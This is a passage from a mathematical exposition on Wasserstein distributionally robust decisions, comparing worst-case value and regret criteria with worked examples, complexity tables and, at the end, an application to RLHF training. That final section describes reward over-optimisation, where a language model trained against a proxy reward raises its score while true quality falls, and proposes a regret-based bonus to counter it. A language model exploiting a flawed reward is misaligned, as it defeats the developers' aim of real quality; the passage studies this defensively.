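where $\bar r$ is the mean of the estimates. At radius 40 this gives $(0.35, 0.30, 0.225, 0.125)$. The weights approach equal division as the radius grows but keep the estimates' order at every finite radius, whereas the $\ell_1$ value-robust choice discards that order completely beyond radius 20. Wang and colleagues state that the formula applies as soon as $\delta$ exceeds $\sum_i(\hat r_i - \hat r_n)$, the total lead over the worst option. It also needs $\delta \ge \sum_i(\hat r_1 - \hat r_i)$. With estimates $(10, 1, 1, 1)$ and radius 10, the first condition holds and the second fails, and the best choice is still the first option alone.

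The regret rule also treats keeping the money differently. Suppose the donor's four charities have these estimated values, and keeping the money is certain to be worth zero. At radius 40, the donor keeps everything under the value-robust rule but gives everything away under the regret rule, in the proportions $(0.35, 0.30, 0.225, 0.125)$, with a worst-case regret of 28.85. Keeping the money can never do harm, but it could mean forgoing a gift worth 50.

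Fiechtner and Blanchet find the same contrast for an investor who dislikes large losses and may hold a riskless asset. As the radius grows, the value-robust portfolio moves entirely into the riskless asset, while the regret-minimising one approaches equal shares of the risky assets. They attribute this to limited liability, since an asset can lose at most 100% but its possible gains have no limit. The donor's case shows that a similar result can occur with several options even when errors in both directions are equally possible.

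### Why the ℓ∞ cost now matters

Under the $\ell_\infty$ cost, the worst case for value lowers every option equally, but the worst case for regret raises one option $i$ by $\delta$ and lowers all the others by $\delta$. The penalty comes from

$$\|e_i-\pi\|_1 = (1-\pi_i) + \sum_{j\ne i}\pi_j = 2(1-\pi_i),$$

which is twice the $\ell_1$ penalty. So the $\ell_\infty$ cost gives the same regret choice as the $\ell_1$ cost with twice the radius. At radius 4:

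| Ground cost | Value-robust choice | Regret choice | Its worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0) | (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0) | 1.5 |
| $\ell_2$ | (0.69, 0.31, 0, 0) | (0.68, 0.32, 0, 0) | 2.47 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.625, 0.375, 0, 0) | 3.75 |

As $p$ in the ground cost rises at a fixed radius, the value-robust choice in this example hedges less and the regret choice hedges more. The $\ell_2$ regret choice has no simple formula, but it solves a small convex program with one constraint for each option. Wang and colleagues also prove that, with three or more options, the penalty for option $i$ depends only on $\pi_i$ when $p = 1$ or $p = \infty$, but for any other $p$ it also depends on how the mixture divides the remaining weight.

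### Bitar's formula for ex-post regret

For an order-1 ball around any centre $P_0$, Bitar proves a result that for values reads

$$\sup_{W_1(P,P_0)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max_i r_i - \langle\pi,r\rangle\big] = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\max_i r_i\big] - \langle\pi,\hat r\rangle + \delta\max_i\|\pi-e_i\|_{p^*}.$$

Let $L$ be the maximum in the last term. The regret at an objective vector $r$ is the largest of the $n$ numbers $\langle e_i - \pi, r\rangle$. Moving $r$ a distance $d$ changes each of these by at most $\|e_i-\pi\|_{p^*}\,d$, so it raises the regret by at most $Ld$. If the average distance is at most $\delta$, the average regret rises by at most $L\delta$.

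The adversary can also get arbitrarily close to this bound. Let $k$ be the option that maximises $\|e_k-\pi\|_{p^*}$. The adversary moves a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability a distance $\delta/\varepsilon$ in the direction that most favours option $k$ over the mixture. This raises the average regret by $L\delta$ minus an amount that vanishes as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Bitar reaches the same formula through duality.

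Such rare, extreme events make the two kinds of regret differ. With all the weight on the first option, radius 4 and the $\ell_1$ cost, the worst-case ex-post regret is 4 and the worst-case ex-ante regret is 2. Suppose the second option is worth 408 instead of 8 with probability 0.01. Its average value is then 12, so the ex-ante regret is 2. Ex-post regret is measured against the second option in the rare case and the first option otherwise, so it is $0.01\cdot398 = 3.98$.

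The term $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\max_i r_i]$ is the same for every mixture, so the choice depends only on the estimated value and the penalty. Under $\ell_1$ the penalty is $\delta(1-\min_i\pi_i)$, and hedging reduces it only if every option gets some weight. If each option other than the first gets a weight of $m$, the estimated value falls by $(2+5+9)m = 16m$ and the penalty falls by $\delta m$. The best $m$ is therefore zero when the radius $\delta$ is below 16 and one quarter when it is above 16, so the choice jumps from the first option alone to equal division.

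| Radius | Value-robust choice | Ex-ante regret | Ex-post regret, order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0) | (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 10 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0) | (0.57, 0.37, 0.07, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 25 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.41, 0.33, 0.21, 0.05) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| 40 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.35, 0.30, 0.225, 0.125) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

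The threshold depends on every option in the list, even those nobody would want. Adding a fifth option with an estimated value of −100 raises the threshold from 16 to 126, which at radius 25 changes the choice from equal division back to the first option alone. This is a good reason to be wary of combining ex-post regret, order 1 and the $\ell_1$ cost. Under the $\ell_2$ cost, the choice changes gradually as the radius grows, and at radius 4 it is about $(0.83, 0.17, 0, 0)$. With a point-mass centre and order $\infty$, no objective vector can move further than $\delta$, and ex-post regret leads to the same choice as ex-ante regret.

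Bitar describes the regret penalty as a pull towards the centre of the permitted set, meaning the permitted point whose distance to the farthest permitted point is smallest. The penalty on value pulls towards the permitted point of smallest norm. On the simplex, these are the same point, equal division. Bitar illustrates the difference with a disc of permitted decisions centred on $(1,1)$. As ambiguity grows, the regret solution moves to the middle of the disc, while the value-robust solution moves towards the edge nearest the origin.

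### When the estimates rank the options correctly

Learned scores often rank options more accurately than they estimate their values. Suppose no two estimates are equal and the true values are an increasing function of the estimates, so the ranking is right even if the estimated values are wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that, under the $\ell_1$ cost and at any given radius, the choice that minimises worst-case regret then has at least as high a true value as the choice that maximises worst-case value.

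An option gets weight in the regret choice only if the radius is more than large enough to lower every better option to its level. The value-robust choice then includes that option too. So if the regret choice uses $k$ options, the value-robust choice spreads its weight equally over at least $k$. The regret choice also gives better options at least as much weight as worse ones. For every $j$, it therefore puts at least as much total weight on the top $j$ options as the value-robust choice does. This means that moving weight up the ranking is enough to turn the value-robust choice into the regret choice, and if the ranking is correct, no such move lowers the true value.

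If the true values are $(9, 6, 5, 4)$, the regret choice at radius 4 is worth 8.25, the value-robust choice 7.5, and the first option alone 9. A decision-maker certain of the ranking would have no reason to hedge, so the theorem really shows that minimising regret loses less value than maximising worst-case value when hedging turns out to be unnecessary.

It also depends on the $\ell_1$ cost. Under $\ell_\infty$, of the two choices, only the value-robust one puts all the weight on the top option, so it does better if the ranking is correct. In the running example at radius 4, it also does slightly better under $\ell_2$ if the ranking is correct.

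If the ranking is wrong, the $\ell_1$ result can reverse. With true values of $(6, 8, 5, 1)$, the regret choice at radius 4 is worth 6.5 and the value-robust choice 7. But at radius 10, with true values of $(8, 10, 5, 1)$, the regret choice is still better, at 8.53 against 7.67. This is because the top two options, though ranked in the wrong order, are both far better than the third, and the value-robust choice puts a third of its weight on the third. In the training experiments by Wang and colleagues, the three learned scores ranked between 73.6% and 95.2% of pairs in the same order as a separate evaluator, so even the best of them only approximately met the theorem's condition.

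Wang and colleagues also compare bounds on how far each choice can fall short of the truly best mixture, $\pi^\circ$. The bound for the value-robust choice is $2\delta\|\pi^\circ\|_*$. The bound for the regret choice is $2\delta$ times the largest dual-norm distance between $\pi^\circ$ and any mixture that could be best. Under $\ell_1$ on the full simplex, both bounds are $2\delta$ whenever more than one option could be best. They differ when all permitted mixtures share some weight. If at least 60% of the weight must go to the first option, then at radius 4 the value-robust bound is at least 4.8 and the regret bound is at most 3.2, because the shared 60% cancels in the distance between two mixtures.

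### Small radii

For many smooth problems, minimising worst-case regret over a small radius gives almost the same decision as optimising under the estimate. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that if the best decision under the estimate is unique and the loss is smooth enough, the smallest achievable worst-case regret grows only like $\delta^2$. As $\delta$ goes to zero, the distance between the regret-minimising decision and that best decision shrinks faster than $\delta$, whereas the value-robust decision typically moves in proportion to $\delta$. Near a smooth optimum, a small error in the decision increases the expected loss by only about the square of the error.

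Kurtz and van Parys illustrate this with a planner who must place a hub to minimise the average squared distance to customers. The best place is the customers' mean location, and the regret of any other place is its squared distance from that mean. If customers can live anywhere, the possible means fill a ball of radius $\delta$ around the estimated mean (for a Wasserstein order of at least 2). The estimated mean therefore minimises worst-case regret at every radius, and that regret is $\delta^2$. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove the same for every strictly convex quadratic loss, as long as neither the decision nor the uncertain quantities are constrained. They add that the result can fail in control problems with several stages, where the controller learns about the distribution along the way.

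When several decisions are equally good under the centre, minimising worst-case regret with a small radius selects the one closest to the others. If the first two options both have an estimated value of 9, then under $\ell_1$ the even split has a worst-case regret of $\delta/2$, compared with $\delta$ for either option alone.

When one design is clearly best, mixtures behave differently from smooth problems because the best mixture is a corner of the simplex. Sanabria shows that with finitely many designs and a unique best one, that design has zero worst-case regret up to some positive radius. In the running example, the first option remains best under every distribution in the ball up to radius 2 under $\ell_1$, 1.41 under $\ell_2$ and 1 under $\ell_\infty$. Beyond those radii, minimising worst-case regret requires hedging across options. Optimising worst-case value requires hedging only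 beyond radius 2 under both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, so under $\ell_2$ hedging starts at a smaller radius for regret than for value.

### Whether regret rewards optimism

Kurtz and van Parys object that regret formulations are "inherently optimistic". Regret can be large because things go unexpectedly well and the decision fails to take advantage. They consider it imprudent to guard against this, because doing so can give less worst-case protection than simply trusting the estimate.

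In the newsvendor's table, for example, the regret-minimising order has a lowest expected profit of 166.55, compared with 167.36 for the order based on the sample alone. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that whether the order rises or falls as the radius grows should depend on the possible gains and losses. When they raise the purchase price from 0.1 to 1.5, an unsold paper costs three times as much as a missed sale, and the regret-minimising order falls as the radius grows. At a price of 1, where the two mistakes cost the same, it equals the order based on the sample alone at every radius they tried.

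The reply explains why regret sometimes leads to bolder decisions, but it doesn't remove the loss of protection. For mixtures, whether this loss occurs depends on the ground cost. Under $\ell_1$, the regret choice never has a lower worst-case value than the top option alone. Moving a weight of $w$ from the top option to another loses $w$ times the gap between them but reduces the penalty on value by $w\delta$, and the water-filling rule only uses options whose gaps are at most $\delta$. Under $\ell_\infty$, the loss occurs whenever the regret choice hedges, because hedging can't reduce the penalty on value. At radius 4, the regret choice has a worst-case value of 5.25, compared with 6 for the first option alone, so someone who would be ruined by a value below 6 should not use regret there.

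Kurtz and van Parys propose a third criterion for predictions with no reliable error limit. It controls the gap between a decision's worst case and the best achievable worst case at every radius rather than just one. In the running example, with the $\ell_1$ cost and radii from 0 to 8, the mixture $(0.625, 0.375, 0, 0)$ minimises the largest gap, keeping it to at most 0.75. The gap reaches 3 at radius 8 for the first option alone, and is 1 at radius zero for the even split.

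## Solving problems where the closed forms no longer hold

The sorting procedures rely on a linear objective, unbounded values, a decision-maker who cares only about expected value, and the simplex as the feasible set. Most problems that break one of these conditions are still tractable, meaning that an algorithm can solve them in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A few are NP-hard. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

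### Values confined to a known range

Suppose the objective vector must lie in a closed convex set $\Xi$, for example because no value can be negative. With a point-mass centre, the averages available to the adversary are the part of the norm ball that lies inside the range:

$$\{s \in \Xi : \|s - \hat r\| \le \delta\}.$$

The average of any distribution on a convex set lies in that set, so the adversary can't reach an average outside it. It can reach any point $s$ in the set by using a point mass at $s$. In the running example at radius 4, putting all the weight on the fourth option now guarantees 0 instead of −3.

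When the centre has several scenarios, their average is no longer enough to compute the guarantee, because values can fall further in some scenarios than in others. Suppose no value can be negative for the two assessors who disagree widely, with vectors $(18, 0, 5, 1)$ and $(0, 18, 5, 1)$. If all the weight is on the first option, the adversary can lower its value only in the first assessor's vector, which has half the probability. Under the $\ell_1$ cost and radius 4, it can lower the 18 there by 8 at order 1, 5.66 at order 2 and 4 at order $\infty$, so the guarantees are 5, 6.17 and 7. When negative values were allowed, the guarantee was 5 at every order. The even split between the first two options still guarantees 7 at every order, because the adversary can take 4 off an 18 in both vectors.

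Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn turn the order-1 problem into a finite convex program. Let $\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_N$ be equally likely scenarios with average $\hat r$, and let $\Xi = \{r : Cr \le d\}$. For a fixed mixture, the adversary moves each scenario $\hat r_i$ to a permitted point $z_i$:

$$\min_{z_1,\dots,z_N}\ \frac1N\sum_i \langle \pi, z_i\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad Cz_i \le d,\quad \frac1N\sum_i\|z_i - \hat r_i\| \le \delta.$$

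Replacing this minimisation with its dual makes it possible to choose the mixture in the same program:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Delta_n,\ \lambda,\ \gamma_i\ge0}\ \langle \pi,\hat r\rangle - \lambda\delta - \frac1N\sum_i\langle\gamma_i,\, d - C\hat r_i\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\pi + C^\top\gamma_i\|_* \le \lambda \ \text{ for all } i.$$

If the only limits are lower limits $l$, the constraint becomes $\|\pi - \gamma_i\|_* \le \lambda$. Removing weight $\gamma_i$ from the penalty in scenario $i$ then lowers that scenario's contribution to the worst-case value by $\gamma_i^\top(\hat r_i - l)$, where $\hat r_i - l$ is how far each option's value can still fall. An option already at its limit can't fall further, so removing its weight doesn't lower the worst-case value. Setting every $\gamma_i$ to zero recovers the dual-norm penalty.

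Under the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ cost, this is a linear program. Its size grows linearly with the number of scenarios and doesn't depend on the radius.

### Risk aversion

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes. (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn write $\alpha$ for this fraction, while Bitar and Fiechtner and Blanchet write $\alpha$ for one minus it. A level of 0.2 in the first convention is a level of 0.8 in the second.)

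The earlier penalty for this measure, $\delta\beta^{-1/q}\|\pi\|_*$, comes from an adversary that leaves the good outcomes alone. It moves only the worst fraction $\beta$ of the probability, so it can move that part a distance $d$ with $\beta d^q = \delta^q$, which gives $d = \delta\beta^{-1/q}$. For the worst 10% of outcomes, the running example with radius 4 and the $\ell_1$ cost gives:

| Wasserstein order | Penalty | Best mixture | Guaranteed average of the worst 10% |
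|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 times the largest weight | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | −4 |
| 2 | 12.65 times the largest weight | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0) | 3.45 |
| $\infty$ | 4 times the largest weight | (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0) | 7 |

For expected value, all three rows would match the last one. A risk-averse decision-maker therefore has to decide whether rare, extreme errors are plausible before choosing the order.

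These figures apply to dividing money among the options. Someone who instead draws a single option at random also faces the risk of drawing a worse one. With an even split between the first two options and correct estimates, the worst 10% of draws yield 8, although the weighted average is 9.

The investor in Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's ten-asset experiment gave the worst 20% of losses ten times the weight of the expected loss. Without limits on returns, the order-1 penalty for this investor is $\delta(1 + 10/0.2)\|\pi\|_* = 51\,\delta\|\pi\|_*$, which is 51 times the penalty at the same radius for someone who cares only about expected value. A radius that cross-validation selects for the first investor is therefore a poor guide for the second.

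Another common measure is the mean minus $\kappa$ standard deviations. At order 2, the adversary can change the mixture's value by at most $D = \delta\|\pi\|_*$ in root-mean-square terms. It can lower every outcome by $a$ and also stretch the outcomes away from their mean, which raises the standard deviation by $b$. These two changes are uncorrelated, so they must satisfy $a^2 + b^2 \le D^2$. The loss $a + \kappa b$ is then at most

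$$\delta\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}\,\|\pi\|_* .$$

At order 1 this measure fails for the same reason as squared error. Moving a tiny amount of probability far enough raises the standard deviation without limit, so every mixture has a worst case of $-\infty$ at any positive radius.

Risk aversion can also apply to regret. Bitar proves that, for the CVaR of ex-post regret over an order-1 ball, the regret penalty is $1/\beta$ times as large. For the worst 10% of regrets ($\beta = 0.1$) in the running example with the $\ell_1$ cost, the decision therefore switches to equal division at radius 1.6 instead of 16. The ball should be centred on a short list of scenarios, because even computing the CVaR accurately under a known continuous distribution can be very hard.

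### Values with kinks

A value is often piecewise linear. If a clinic needs both staff and medicine, the number of patients it treats is the smaller of two linear functions. CVaR also has this form, since

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(V) = \max_\tau\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\tau,\ \tau - \tfrac1\beta(\tau - V)\big)\Big].$$

When the value is the smallest of $K$ linear functions, the adversary can split each scenario's probability into $K$ parts and move each part to a different point. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's linear program for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ costs then has constraints for each pair of scenario and function. The decision can also be a variable in the program if the slopes and intercepts depend linearly on it. With limits on the values, CVaR requires only $K = 2$ and one extra variable, $\tau$.

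If the uncertain quantities in such a value are unbounded, the order-1 penalty is $\delta$ times the value's greatest steepness. For the newsvendor, this steepness is the selling price, whatever the order quantity. Maximising worst-case profit over an order-1 ball of any radius therefore gives the same order quantity as maximising profit under the sample. The value-robust newsvendor in the previous section ordered fewer papers because it used an order-2 ball.

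When the value is instead the *largest* of $K$ linear functions, a linear program still gives the worst case for a fixed decision. But if the functions depend on the decision, finding the best decision is a non-convex problem. It is also non-convex when the decision-maker wants to limit the probability of missing a target. For example, at radius 1 and order 1 under the $\ell_1$ cost, the worst-case probability that the value is at most 7 is 1/3 for the first option alone and 1/4 for an even split between the first and second. These probabilities are easy to compute, but finding the best mixture is harder in general.

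### Decisions with a later corrective stage

In a two-stage problem, the decision-maker acts, learns the uncertain quantities and then makes a correction. The difficulty depends on what is uncertain.

Suppose first that only the values of the possible corrections are uncertain. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's program then has a single planned correction $y_i$ for each scenario, and it remains small. In the extreme case where the decision-maker can wait and choose the whole mixture afterwards, the order-1 worst-case value is

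$$\max_{y_1,\dots,y_N\in\Delta_n}\ \frac1N\sum_i\langle y_i,\hat r_i\rangle - \delta\max_i\|y_i\|_* .$$

Suppose the centre gives probability one half each to $(10, 8, 5, 1)$ and $(8, 10, 5, 1)$. At radius zero, waiting is worth 10 and choosing now is worth 9. At radius 1 under the $\ell_1$ cost, waiting guarantees 9 and choosing now guarantees 8.5. From radius 2 onwards, the guarantees are equal. With a point-mass centre, waiting never improves the guarantee, because there is only one scenario to plan for.

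When the uncertainty is in the requirements, such as the demand that a correction must meet, the value of the best correction is the smallest of a finite number of linear functions, and that number may be exponentially large. With 20 products, each of which may end up short or in surplus, there are $2^{20}$ combinations, more than a million, so the linear program, although exact, is too large to be useful.

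Some of these problems have enough structure to keep the number of linear functions small. If the total cost is the sum of the products' costs and the ground cost adds the errors across products, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's method can treat each product separately. Each scenario then needs 40 linear functions instead of a million.

### Other feasible sets

When the aim is to maximise worst-case value, extra linear constraints can be added to the program, as before. Regret is harder to handle because the earlier formulas require a maximum over all alternatives $v$ in the feasible set, which is now a general set $\mathcal X$. For a decision $x$, the quantity to maximise is $\langle v - x,\hat r\rangle + \delta\|v-x\|_*$ for ex-ante regret and $\delta\|v-x\|_*$ for the ex-post penalty. Each maximum again lies at a corner, but $\mathcal X$ may have far more corners than the simplex, which has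 $n$. Bitar notes that when the corners of the feasible set are listed, the problem is a convex program with one constraint for each corner.

A short list of inequalities can describe a set with a huge number of corners. Suppose a funder can support each of 40 equally expensive projects in full or in part, and must spend exactly enough to support 20 in full. The set of possible allocations has about 138 billion corners. Bitar points out that computing the ex-post penalty over polytopes described by inequalities is NP-hard for every $\ell_p$ ground cost except $\ell_1$. Computing ex-ante regret is NP-hard in the same cases, because it reduces to the ex-post penalty when all the estimates are zero.

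Under $\ell_1$, the distance $\|v-x\|_\infty$ is the largest difference in any single coordinate. For ex-ante regret, the funder therefore only needs to maximise $\langle v,\hat r\rangle + \delta v_j$ and $\langle v,\hat r\rangle - \delta v_j$ for each coordinate $j$. These maxima do not depend on $x$, so the funder solves 80 linear programs once and then one more to find the best division.

**Sequential policies.** In a Markov decision process with known transition probabilities, a policy's value is linear in the rewards. Each reward's weight is the expected discounted number of visits to its state-action pair, and linear equations determine which visit counts are possible. Maximising worst-case value over uncertain rewards is therefore another convex program. The discounted visit counts always sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so the $\ell_\infty$ cost again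 never changes which policy is chosen.

With 50 states and 10 actions, there are $10^{50}$ deterministic policies, so listing the corners is impractical. Under the $\ell_1$ cost, however, we can find the worst-case regret by solving 1,000 ordinary decision problems, each with one of the 500 rewards raised or lowered by $\delta$. This method doesn't carry over to uncertain transition probabilities, because the policy's value isn't linear in them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives efficient algorithms for uncertain transition probabilities when the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others.

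**Yes-or-no choices.** Suppose the decision-maker must pick exactly two of the four options in full. Every pair has the same dual norm and therefore the same penalty, so the pair with the highest estimates is always the value-robust one. Under $\ell_1$ at radius 10, it guarantees $18 - 10 = 8$. Hedging can help only if the decision-maker may draw the pair at random. Giving equal probability to the three pairs from the top three options guarantees 8.67.

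In some problems the worst element determines the result, as when a ride-sharing service wants to shorten the longest wait among its passengers. Xie, Zhang and Ahmed (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Bottleneck Combinatorial Problems*, prove that the robust choice is also optimal for the sample in such problems. The adversary can add exactly $\delta$ to the highest cost of any choice, so robustness changes the guarantee but not the ranking of choices. They suggest using the guarantee to identify choices that are practically as good as the best, and picking the one whose result varies least in the sample. If the service can match passengers after learning the travel times, even evaluating the worst case requires solving a mixed-integer program for each scenario.

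Xu and Burer (2017), in *A Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Bound on the Expected Optimal Value*, study the highest expected value a decision-maker could reach by choosing after seeing the objective vector. Ex-post regret uses this kind of benchmark. Their exact reformulation for an order-2 Wasserstein ball is intractable, so they compute an upper bound with semidefinite programs, a class of convex programs over matrices. As the sample grew, the bound converged to the true value in two applications without yes-or-no variables, but not in a third.

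### Ex-ante regret with piecewise-linear losses

Ex-ante regret becomes hard to evaluate once the objective has kinks, even on simple feasible sets. Fiechtner and Blanchet consider losses that are the largest of $K$ linear functions, each the sum of a term in the decision and a term in the uncertain quantities. They prove that deciding whether the worst-case regret of a *given* decision is at least 2/3 is NP-hard. This holds at order 1 with the $\ell_1$ cost, which makes everything else in the problem linear. The proof is a reduction from the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that each given group of three contains exactly one true variable.

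For the same losses, maximising worst-case value is tractable, and so is minimising the largest regret over a set of outcomes. The difficulty comes from requiring the same benchmark alternative in every scenario. The adversary's best alternative is a corner of the feasible set when the objective is linear, but it can lie anywhere in the set when the objective has kinks. Changing that alternative also changes where the adversary should move each scenario.

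Some special cases can still be solved efficiently. For a newsvendor with one product, Fiechtner and Blanchet split the alternative order quantities into those below and those above the chosen one. The adversary's problem is concave on each side, which leads to a polynomial-time algorithm for Wasserstein distances of every finite order.

For the general case, there is an exact method and a relaxation. The exact method solves a non-convex program to global optimality for each candidate decision, so it suits only small problems. The relaxation lets the adversary use different benchmarks for different parts of a scenario's probability, as long as their weighted average is the same in every scenario. This gives a single convex program whose value lies between the ex-ante and the ex-post regret. The relaxation is exact at radius zero and once the radius reaches the greatest distance between two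 possible outcomes.

In between, and for bounded sets, the relaxation overstates the regret by at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ is the steepness of the loss. This guarantee is weak. The difference between two losses of steepness $L$ has steepness at most $2L$, so $2L\delta$ is also the most that ambiguity could add to the regret in the first place. The case for the relaxation therefore rests on experiments:

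- For the one-product newsvendor with 1,000 draws and a purchase price of 0.1, the relaxed order stayed very close to the exact one up to a radius of about 6, and its regret stayed even closer. At a price of 1.5, the two orders were indistinguishable at every radius tested.
- For two products with linked demand and 100 draws, the relaxed decision's regret was nearly indistinguishable from the minimum. The exact method couldn't handle larger samples.
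- An earlier relaxation by Cho and Yang gave slightly tighter bounds and decisions of similar quality on a one-product problem with 300 draws. It is itself NP-hard to compute, and it could take well over 90 seconds where the convex program took about 0.1.

Portfolios are harder because the loss multiplies the decision by the uncertain returns. Fiechtner and Blanchet's extension searches around a few chosen benchmark portfolios, and its additional error grows with the distance from these to the other permitted portfolios. They could compare it with the exact solution only for one risky asset with ten observations. As the radius grew in that test, the risky holding in the exact regret solution first fell and later returned to full investment, and the relaxation followed the same path. They had no exact solution for ten assets, and they warn that the approximation may get worse at large radii.

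The table assumes an order-1 ball and a centre with a moderate number of scenarios. "Polytope" means a set described by linear inequalities.

| Objective (as a value) | Feasible set | Criterion | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no limits on values | Simplex | Worst-case value | Sorting and one scan for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ |
| Linear, values in a known range | Polytope | Worst-case value | Linear program for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ |
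| Linear | Polytope | Worst-case CVaR | Linear program for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ |
| Smallest of $K$ linear functions | Polytope | Worst-case value | Linear program for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ |
| Largest of $K$ linear functions | Polytope | Worst-case value | Easy to evaluate, non-convex to optimise |
| Later correction, uncertain values | Polytope | Worst-case value | Linear program for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ |
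| Later correction, uncertain requirements | Polytope | Worst-case value | Linear program of exponential size in general |
| Linear | Listed corners | Ex-ante or ex-post regret | Convex program with one constraint for each corner |
| Linear | Polytope | Ex-ante or ex-post regret, $\ell_1$ cost | $2n + 1$ linear programs |
| Linear | Polytope | Ex-ante or ex-post regret, other $\ell_p$ costs | NP-hard |
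| One-product newsvendor | Order quantity | Ex-ante regret | Polynomial |
| Smallest of $K$ linear functions | Polytope | Ex-ante regret | NP-hard, with a convex relaxation |

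## Training a language model against an uncertain reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers. An algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers need the reward model because this step requires scoring far more answers than people could rate. The gains can be large. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 result in which raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training.

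The learned score is only a proxy, and optimising it too hard makes the answers worse. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2023, with a second, stronger reward model standing in for the true reward. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It resembles the optimizer's curse, but here the errors also depend on the decision, because training shifts probability towards answers unlike those that people compared, where the reward model has to extrapolate.

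A common safeguard is to penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current model and the initial one. Wang and colleagues object that this only limits how far the model can follow a faulty reward, so they change the reward instead.

### Complete answers as options

As before, the options are the complete answers to one prompt, and the ambiguity set is centred on a point mass at their learned scores. An answer's true value is its average value to the population of users. The aim is to minimise worst-case ex-ante regret under the $\ell_1$ cost.

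If a model could set its probabilities for each prompt independently, the problem would split into one small problem per prompt, because neither the model's nor the adversary's choice for one prompt would restrict the other prompts. The water-filling rule would then give the exact solution. A real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training has to compromise between them. Nobody can list all the answers either, or set their probabilities directly. What training can do is sample answers and use the identity

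$$\nabla_\theta\langle \pi_\theta, \hat r\rangle = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. In words, the algorithm samples answers and makes each one more probable in proportion to its score.

### A bonus for good answers with little probability

Apart from a constant, minimising the worst-case regret means maximising

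$$\langle \pi, \hat r\rangle - \max_i(\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i).$$

The derivative with respect to $\pi_i$ is $\hat r_i$, plus $\delta$ if option $i$ attains the maximum. Robust training is therefore ordinary training with a bonus of $\delta$ for one answer, the one with the highest $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$. That answer has a high score but not much probability. In the running example with radius 4:

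| Current mixture | $\hat r_i - 4\pi_i$ | Option that gets the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (6, 8, 5, 1) | Second |
| (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0) | (7, 7, 5, 1) | First and second tie |
| (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0) | (8, 6, 5, 1) | First |

In the first row, the second option's adjusted score is $8 + 4 = 12$, which is higher than the first option's 10, so training moves probability to the second option. In the last row, training moves probability back to the first. At the tie, giving 1 of the bonus to the first option and 3 to the second brings both scores to 11, so training no longer moves probability. The tie is the regret choice found earlier.

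Value-robust training subtracts $\delta$ from the most probable answer's score instead, however good that answer is.

The $\ell_1$ cost matters here because a training run samples only a few answers. For an answer with probability 0.2, the norm $\|e_i - \pi\|_{p^*}$ in the regret penalty is 0.8 under $\ell_1$, however the remaining probability is distributed. Under $\ell_2$, it is 1.13 if one other answer has all the remaining probability and 0.89 if four answers share it equally. An algorithm that has sampled 16 answers can compute the probability of each, but not how the model divides the rest among the answers it hasn't sampled.

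### Estimating the bonus from sampled answers

The answer with the highest $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$ has probably not been sampled. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with a smoothed version,

$$\tau\log\sum_i \exp\big((\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i)/\tau\big),$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets the amount of smoothing. The bonus is then divided among all answers in proportion to $\exp((\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i)/\tau)$, and the algorithm can estimate each share from a sample.

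Smoothing can weaken the hedge. In the running example at radius 4, the exact rule puts 0.75 on the first option, while the smoothed rule puts about 0.90 on it at temperature 1 and everything on it at temperature 2. The temperature has the same unit as the scores, so a suitable value depends on their scale.

The smoothed maximum exceeds the true one by at most $\tau\log n$, which is 2.8 for four options at temperature 2. For language, this bound is too loose to be useful. With answers of up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a vocabulary of 150,000, $\log n$ is about 1,500 and the bound at the same temperature is about 3,000, while the gains in the experiment below are between 1 and 3. Nearly all of those possible answers are gibberish, and they outnumber the sensible ones so heavily that the exact smoothed bonus would go almost entirely to them. Sampling avoids this because the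 model hardly ever writes gibberish. The algorithm in effect hedges among the answers it has sampled, so the theorem about the full simplex is more useful for guiding its design than for describing what it does.

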